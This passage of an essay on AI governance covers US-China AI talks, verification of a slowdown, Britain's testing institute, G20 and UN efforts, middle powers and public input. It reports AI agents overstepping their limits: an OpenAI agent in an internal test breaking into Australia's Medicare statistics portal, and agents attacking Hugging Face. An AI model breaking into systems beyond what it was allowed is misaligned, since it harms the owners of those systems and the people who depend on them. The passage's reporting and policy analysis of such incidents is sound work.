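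Beijing has rejected the American laboratories' calls to slow down as fearmongering. A slowdown now would leave American companies in front, and Amodei wants to combine it with continued limits on chip exports to China, so Beijing has reasons for suspicion that have little to do with safety. Its rejection therefore doesn't show that it would reject better terms. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

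### The dialogue and the missing November meeting

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments began a new series in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opened the new series during trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry described their exchange as the first on AI within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could end them. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

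When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026".

It is unclear whether this exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but neither government is known to have announced afterwards that it happened. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their summit would advance the dialogue, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The White House could perhaps count that discussion as the promised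 exchange. But the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farming, so the two leaders can hardly have done the detailed work there.

Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a republished commentary by a Chinese state-media account, proposed that the United States and China define what counts as a major risk, agree which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring in other countries. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

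The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, and asks how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. But a government can only explain an incident it knows about, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials could not have given Beijing an accurate explanation during that week. The channel therefore depends on domestic laws that make laboratories detect and report such incidents.

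Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that neither side put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, the principle would allow the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support in February.

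### Why each country thinks it must race

The American case for speed is in the preface to the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), where Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Bessent argues that the laboratories' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about American models. It combines two claims:

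1. The other country will carry on whether or not we slow down.
2. Letting it get ahead would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying.

Verification can address only the first claim. The second depends on which danger one considers greatest. Coming second could be disastrous if the main danger is a hostile government with a powerful and obedient AI. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, it matters much less which country builds it, and hurrying makes disaster more likely.

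Bessent's remarks weaken the case for hurrying. He thinks China's effort to build its own chips is "probably many years behind". A country that far ahead can give up some of its lead to be more careful, as the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests. He may be wrong about the lead, but an official can't consistently cite a large lead as proof of success and then say it is too small to allow slowing down.

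### What verification would have to show

Past arms control gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which was possible partly because the treaty had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each superpower station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

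For an agreement on AI, inspectors would have to establish four things:

- where nearly all the advanced chips are;
- whether companies are using them for forbidden training;
- whether the best models inside each laboratory stay within the agreed limits;
- all of this soon enough for the other country to respond.

If inspectors counting chips lost track of 10,000 Nvidia H100s for a year, they could miss the training of a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take a little under ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold for such a model. Smugglers have probably already moved more than 10,000 chips into China. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, 1,250 hidden chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Inspectors would then need to find ever smaller clusters,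 or the agreement would have to expire before clusters became too small to find.

How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat depends on which country is ahead. Suppose an agreement halves the pace of AI development in both countries, and the United States starts six months ahead. If China secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month on the United States every month and needs a year to catch up. If the United States cheats for a year, it doubles its lead. American officials could therefore tolerate inspections that take several months to catch a violation, while Chinese officials would have more reason to worry that the gap was becoming permanent. On these assumptions, China would be taking at least as large a risk as the United States, although Americans usually object that China could not be trusted to keep an agreement.

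Inspectors would also have to do this without learning how to copy the models or sabotage the data centres. The American laboratories have been reluctant to give even a friendly evaluator an employee's full access, so they are unlikely to admit Chinese officials. Each government could more realistically start by inspecting its own laboratories thoroughly and letting neutral experts check the inspections. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He may well be right, but governments could begin counting chips and testing inspection methods without a treaty.

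### The case for not slowing down

Even a perfectly verified slowdown would have drawbacks. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths. That is a large sacrifice to ask for based on predictions, and the people who would die waiting for a medicine have no more say than the people endangered by a reckless laboratory.

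On the same figures, the case for delay could also be very strong. Six million is about 0.07% of the world's population. If a year's delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. Many people at the laboratories put the total risk far above that, but the comparison depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and a year in which safety researchers learned nothing would reduce it very little.

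There are two other good arguments against a slowdown. Defenders need capable models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and the attackers may not slow down. A slowdown also requires a government strong enough to enforce it, and that government could use the same power against companies that displease it. Both arguments are strongest against a long, general halt and much weaker against requiring a laboratory to fix a model that attacks strangers before training a better one.

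### Whether a government answers for declining to act

American law gives people little help if their government decides not to protect them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son but left the boy with him. The father then beat him again, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence.

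The European Court of Human Rights takes a different view of dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew of a real danger and did not take the necessary measures.

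The European reasoning is closer to how people ordinarily think about responsibility. It also fits Miller's theory, since a government has both the capacity to protect its citizens and a special tie to them. A president whose own laboratories have warned him cannot plead ignorance, and if he decides to do nothing, he has to justify that decision. He might be able to justify it if slowing down really would give a hostile state a decisive advantage.

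But that argument excuses a government only from measures that would make it lose the lead. It does not excuse the White House for keeping its review framework secret, or Congress for failing to require incident reports. Publishing the framework, requiring the reports and funding the verification research requested in the July letter would not noticeably slow an American laboratory, so the case against the American government is strongest on these measures. China's government likewise has no good excuse for exempting internal research from its safety rules, since it could require tests without stopping the work.

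The two governments differ in who can hold them accountable. American voters can remove a president or a Congress, courts can block unlawful orders, and journalists can investigate both. These checks work slowly, and a single issue rarely decides an election. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and the courts and the press answer to the Communist Party. China's leaders may have more power to steer their country's laboratories than Trump has to steer America's, but nobody inside China can reliably hold them accountable for how they use it.

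### Whether rivals can share a duty

The United States and China are each group agents, but they do not form one together because they have no common procedure for making decisions about AI. Their dialogue does not provide one, and it may have missed its second meeting. In Collins's scheme, the two countries therefore have no duty as a pair, but each has a duty to help create a body that could make such decisions.

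Each country's duty must include steps that don't depend on what the other does. If each were obliged only to slow down when the other did, both could keep racing until disaster without breaching that duty, because neither would have slowed down. Each government could say publicly what limits it would accept and what evidence it would need, and could start collecting the same evidence about its own laboratories.

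Either government would lose very little by proposing a fair agreement, even if the other refused, and it would learn how the other responds to a fair offer. Neither can show that the other would reject such an agreement, because neither has proposed one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Either could begin there by proposing a definition of an AI incident and naming the official who will take the other government's calls about one.

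## Countries without frontier laboratories

Most governments have no frontier laboratory to license, inspect or halt, but their citizens are still exposed to what laboratories in other countries do, as Australians learned in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

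OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

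OpenAI therefore knew for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia, and the government then took nine days to inform its own leader. The government's delay probably did little harm this time, but it could have been serious if an agent had still been inside the system.

### What parliament could compel

A Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October, but neither went. According to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI said the invitation had come too late, and Anthropic reportedly asked for another date for the same reason. OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing of parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full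 public glare* (2026) that Altman declined to attend that hearing too, but Stan reports that the committee had not asked for him.

Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt by jailing a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000. But a committee can do little to enforce a summons against someone who stays in San Francisco, and the fine would be trivial for OpenAI. The company presumably sent Kwon because it wanted Australia's goodwill.

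The committee questioned Kwon and judged his answers, which is most of what Mark Bovens requires of a forum. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon apologised and admitted that OpenAI should have told Australia much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed, so Australia's ability to hold OpenAI to account depended on the company reporting itself.

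The committee could only report findings and recommendations to parliament, as *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) explains. It could not penalise OpenAI for the breach, inspect its models or change how it tests them. The 1987 act also stops courts from relying on what witnesses tell a committee, so a prosecutor could not use Kwon's admissions against OpenAI. This protection makes witnesses speak more openly, as a similar rule does in American air crash investigations.

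### What followed

OpenAI says it now notifies victims immediately, even before it understands what happened. It told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This was a large improvement, but it came the week before the hearing, so it was probably caused by bad publicity and can't have been caused by the committee's questions.

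The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began considering whether OpenAI had broken the country's laws. The main federal offence of gaining unauthorised access to data requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. But Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, which is close to how Peter French and Christian List think about corporate responsibility. A prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins, which is not quite the same as failing to watch its agents closely enough.

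Ministers are also considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and they plan an AI safety law for 2027. The breach strengthened the case for this law, but Webb and colleagues wrote in August that the government had already announced it for early 2027.

Parliament had more success getting explanations from its own government. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In one message, an official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Officials were still checking what the agent had done, but the portal had been offline for three days, so the case for secrecy was fairly weak.

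### What Britain's testing rests on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to find dangers in AI models before their release. The government founded it in November 2023, after a meeting between the prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

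AISI has no legal right to see a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons points out that AISI is not a regulator, and lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or halt a model's release. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which depend on three things:

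- *Usefulness.* AISI finds flaws that developers can fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on some of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart.
- *The threat of a law.* In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain might regulate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.
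- *American permission.* Washington can press its companies to keep their models at home.

In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain regained access after 17 days. Narayan said afterwards that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

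Britain could reduce this dependence by law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that an earlier government response to parliament promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but AISI still has no statutory right of access. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Britain also has some power over Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the US government forbade an American company to hand over a model, Britain could keep that model off its market but could not stop the company from using it in California.

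### Britain's proposal to the G20

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
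2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI was to publish draft standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The principles do not specify who may step in. If only the developer may step in, the principles add little to what the laboratories already promise. The compact would need national laws to let a government step in, and Britain itself has not passed such laws.

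ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that in September Burnham cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to implement. The comparison is encouraging about how quickly countries could act, but less so about how much power they would have. Most G20 members had large banks to regulate in 2008, whereas nearly all frontier laboratories are in two member countries, and President Trump has rejected international guardrails.

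The G20's record on AI is cooperative but weak. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 G20 documents that found no language of competition or rivalry about AI. Turobov takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive tension elsewhere. But the G20's 2019 AI principles are not binding, and its two largest members kept racing each other on AI while signing such texts. In November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for an AI compact with similar principles, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

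Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit in November 2027. AISI had just warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. If AISI is right, Britain has a strong reason to pass its own law while it negotiates.

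### What the UN panel may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives countries without frontier laboratories a source of advice that neither AI companies nor the US government controls. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

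The panel's mandate is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Each year it presents a report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", to a dialogue among governments. It can also publish shorter briefs, like the one on the Hugging Face breach.

Governments that disagree about policy are more likely to accept a panel that doesn't tell them what to do. The larger weakness is that the panel can't demand evidence, so if a laboratory hides an incident, the panel knows no more about it than anyone else. A government that wants to act on the panel's findings still has to find its own way to apply pressure.

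### Countries that mainly import AI

Many governments have less capacity to govern AI than Australia or Britain. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries and jurisdictions on how far they govern AI in ways that protect people, and the average was about 35 out of 100. The data end in September 2025, so they do not cover the reaction to the incidents of 2026.

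Of the 135 governments Adams and colleagues studied, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. The study found evidence that governments were implementing 55% of active policy frameworks overall and 45% of those in the Global South. Binding rules supported 58% of active frameworks in the Global North and 22% in the Global South.

In one foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme blames shortages of infrastructure, money, technical expertise and bargaining power. In the other, Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, stresses bargaining power, because these countries must regulate technologies they depend on and can't yet replace. He points out that Peru has written a comprehensive binding AI law, so a lack of legal skill can't be the whole explanation.

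Dhar's explanation is plausible, but the index can't show how often a government gave up a rule because a foreign supplier objected, since it measures what governments do and does not assess AI companies. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained since the index's first edition, which suggests that the gap between North and South partly reflects membership of a large bloc that legislates together.

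Dependence on foreign suppliers also explains some failures better than others. A government that buys its AI from abroad may struggle to make the supplier explain a model, but it can still tell its own citizens where it uses AI. Fewer than one in five governments require this disclosure.

### What a coalition would need

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in January 2026 that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but less than a superpower's, must act together. They have three main ways to do so on AI.

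*Market access.* Suppose a laboratory makes $1 billion a year in Australia, and Australia demands a safety measure that would cost it $3 billion a year. The laboratory would do better to leave. If ten countries of that size made the same demand, leaving would cost it $10 billion a year, so it would do better to comply. It would still comply if six of the ten dropped the demand, but not if eight did. The countries would therefore need a way to resist being pressured one at a time. Canada, for example, dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The demand would also have to cover internal testing, since that is when the Medicare breach happened. And the countries would have to be willing to lose the models if the laboratory refused.

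The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan is home to TSMC, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips. Their governments could block exports unless the laboratories that eventually used the chips accepted inspection. To do this, they would need legal powers, records of where the chips ended up, and enough unity to withstand American retaliation. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego. These countries can make a stronger threat than any other middle powers, but using it would be very risky.

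*Shared institutes.* Ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several already use its testing software. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, explains that a central institution can lower costs and improve coordination, but may be more vulnerable to failure or capture. He adds that experts often think monitoring is ineffective without enough enforcement. A joint institute would therefore need a right of access to laboratories, and its members would need to agree in advance how to respond if a laboratory refused access or failed a test. They might, for example, all stop buying the company's models for government use.

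A joint institute could do some useful work even without access. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Each victim saw only its own case, but an institute could collect the reports, look for patterns and warn others.

For these countries, the best combination of tools seems to be control over market access and a shared institute, because the institute could advise members when to use their buying power. The EU would be the obvious partner, since it already has a large market and an AI law. But such a coalition would be more likely to secure inspections and quick incident reports than a halt to training, because a halt could cost a laboratory more than all of these markets are worth to it.

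### Which duties remain

Because duty requires ability, Australia has no duty to stop OpenAI from training a model, and Peru has no duty to test every frontier model before release. But countries that can't do these things may be able to do others, and some could become more able. A lifeguard who never learned to swim can't excuse himself by saying he was unable to reach the drowning child. Similarly, Britain can't use AISI's lack of legal powers as an excuse for long, because parliament could grant them.

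Every government can prepare to some extent. Kwon told the Australian committee that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was correct, although it was awkward coming from OpenAI, which had just broken into a website, and it doesn't reduce the company's blame. Services Australia could also have arranged, at little cost, for someone to read urgent warnings at night and pass them on within hours.

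Governments can also refuse to buy a model from a company that won't answer their questions. They don't need another country's consent to do this, but it would not have protected Medicare, because the agent came in over the internet. Refusing may also be expensive for a country whose hospitals or farmers depend on the model. A government that wants to keep this option should avoid relying on a single supplier.

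Since these countries have no common procedure for making decisions, the duty to organise falls on each of them separately, and those with more to offer should do more. South Korea and the Netherlands could help design a supply-chain agreement, and Britain could open AISI's work to a joint board. A country that can barely staff a privacy regulator owes much less, perhaps only its vote at the UN, some of its incident reports and honesty about its government's use of AI.

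## The public

Most governments that might inspect AI models or refuse to buy them have never asked their citizens what they want from AI. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned little responsibility for AI's risks to affected members of the public. But people with no duty to steer a technology may still have a right to a say in it, and in 2026 voters and residents turned out to have some power too.

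### Who deserves a say

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why villagers downstream of a planned dam can demand a hearing even if the dam is in another country. Transformative AI could change or end anyone's life, so the principle seems to give everyone a say in it.

But being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. A laboratory might likewise claim that its research is its own business. But the rejected men lose nothing they had a right to, whereas a laboratory that endangers people's lives threatens something they have a right to. A narrower principle therefore seems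 better: people deserve a say in decisions that put their lives or basic rights at serious risk. This principle covers training a model that might escape control, but not setting the price of a ChatGPT subscription.

Another difficulty, which the political theorist Robert Goodin raised in 2007, is that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the result depends partly on who takes part. He concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything. Giving everyone a vote would be absurd for a town's parking rules but less so for a technology that could kill everyone. Having a say can also mean something weaker than a vote, such as a hearing, an elected representative or a right to sue.

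### Whether to democratize AI

Technology companies often use "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people access to it. New Global Politics objects that democracy also requires a fair, free and equal procedure for making collective decisions. Someone with a free chatbot account can use a model but has no control over its successor.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, and gives five reasons:

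- Much AI does not exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
- Legislatures, courts and agencies already govern it.
- Participation takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others.
- The public may overlook moral problems or create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics by identifying eight arguments they consider initially plausible but mistaken.

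Himmelreich's third reason is a good argument against holding a public meeting about every product. His first two are weaker when applied to frontier laboratories, because these laboratories impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and no American official can stop them from training a dangerous model. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, complains that Washington has been building its AI policy from executive orders and companies' own proposals, without a vote in any legislature. Congress could address much of that complaint by creating a federal agency that has the power to block models and that Congress can question. This would not require citizens to attend more meetings, and Himmelreich could support it too.

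### People who do not exist yet

Future generations have as much at stake as anyone, but they can't vote, protest or answer a poll. It is also hard to say how a reckless decision would wrong them. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a laboratory's recklessness leaves the world poorer in 2150, the people living then could not complain that caution would have made them better off, because other people would have existed instead. Many philosophers conclude that a decision can be wrong without making any particular person worse off.

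Somebody alive today has to speak for future people, and there are several ways to do it. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies, which must publish a response and give their reasons if they reject the advice. In Yahaba, Japan, researchers asked some residents in 2015 to plan for the town as if they were living in 2060. These residents gave more weight to long-term needs than those who planned as themselves.

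A guardian for future people is hard to hold accountable because the people she represents can never dismiss her, and people alive today may dismiss her for doing her job. Israel appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001, and some members of parliament came to resent his interference with legislation. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him. A guardian also has to guess what future people will want. Her guesses are most reliable for things nearly anyone would want, such as being alive and being able to change institutions inherited from earlier generations.

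This would make her more cautious about AI than a politician who thinks only of living voters, some of whom could die if a slowdown delayed a cure. Someone born in 2150 loses almost nothing if the cure arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, but could lose everything if haste leads to a permanent disaster.

### What the public tells pollsters

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI to develop more carefully. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That autumn, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, found that 64% favoured holding back superintelligence and 5% favoured the status quo, as reported in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By November 2026, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than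 good, according to the NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The exact percentages depend a lot on how the questions are worded. Few people object to waiting until something is safe if the question mentions no downside. Gallup mentioned slower development, but not what people might give up as a result, such as a medicine or a lead over China.

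Questions about who should manage AI are even more sensitive to wording. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. More than half of each group chose international management, while about 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose technology companies. But the international option combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and charities, so someone who trusted Amnesty International and disliked the United Nations could have chosen it.

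An older survey found more trust in companies. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's interest (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). They found that 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", against 26% for the federal government. People trusted each large company named in the survey less than "tech companies" as a category. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Americans who want rules for AI may therefore not trust the government to write them.

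Opinions also influence elections less than their popularity suggests. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want AI to slow down and 30 want it to speed up. If only two of the 70 would change their vote over AI, but four of the 30 would, a candidate gains by siding with the minority. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

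### The superintelligence petition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described the statement as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

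The second condition would give the public a veto, which is far more than the employees of frontier laboratories requested in *Pacing the Frontier*. But the condition doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, how much would be enough, or whose buy-in is needed. An American referendum would leave out most of the people at risk, and a government could claim buy-in after a single favourable poll.

The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, or about one for every 115,000 people in the world. That is too few to prove much about public opinion, and signing takes almost no effort. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that others know it too. A conservative who worries about AI may be more willing to say so after seeing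 Bannon's name on the list.

The statement was not addressed to any institution that had to reply. By contrast, the European Commission must respond to a citizens' initiative that collects a million valid signatures and reaches minimum numbers in at least seven EU countries. It can refuse the request but must give reasons. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, more than 60 online creators launched a campaign called Team Human on 3 October 2026. The campaign asks for an international agreement to slow AI, which is at least something governments could do.

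### Asking 1,000 Americans to write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the organisers screened for some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They didn't discuss the statements with each other as a jury would, so the process was closer to a survey whose respondents wrote most of the questions.

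Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, with a small correction when few people had voted. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 90% of that group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49, so it ranks higher although fewer people support it. This method protects minorities from being outvoted, but it favours uncontroversial rules. For example, the groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and the researchers adopted no rule on that question.

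Anthropic's researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest as principles for training. They then trained one model on this "public constitution" and another on the company's own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability.

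Anthropic kept the final say. It helped choose the question and the sample, decided which statements to discard, and did not release the model. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI made a similar effort in August 2025, when it compared the views of about 1,000 people with its rules for its models and adopted some of the changes they suggested. Neither company asked participants whether it should build more powerful models, or how quickly.

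Deliberation can have more influence when a government organises it. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament then held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. A similar assembly could discuss how much risk a country should accept from AI, if parliament first promised to vote on its recommendations.

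### What money bought in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups focused on AI spent heavily in the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). People who own AI companies therefore funded much of the campaign advertising about AI that reached voters who wanted those companies to have less influence.

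Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, though two of the races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported on them. Public First supported 17 candidates, and ten won. These figures are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain his loss.

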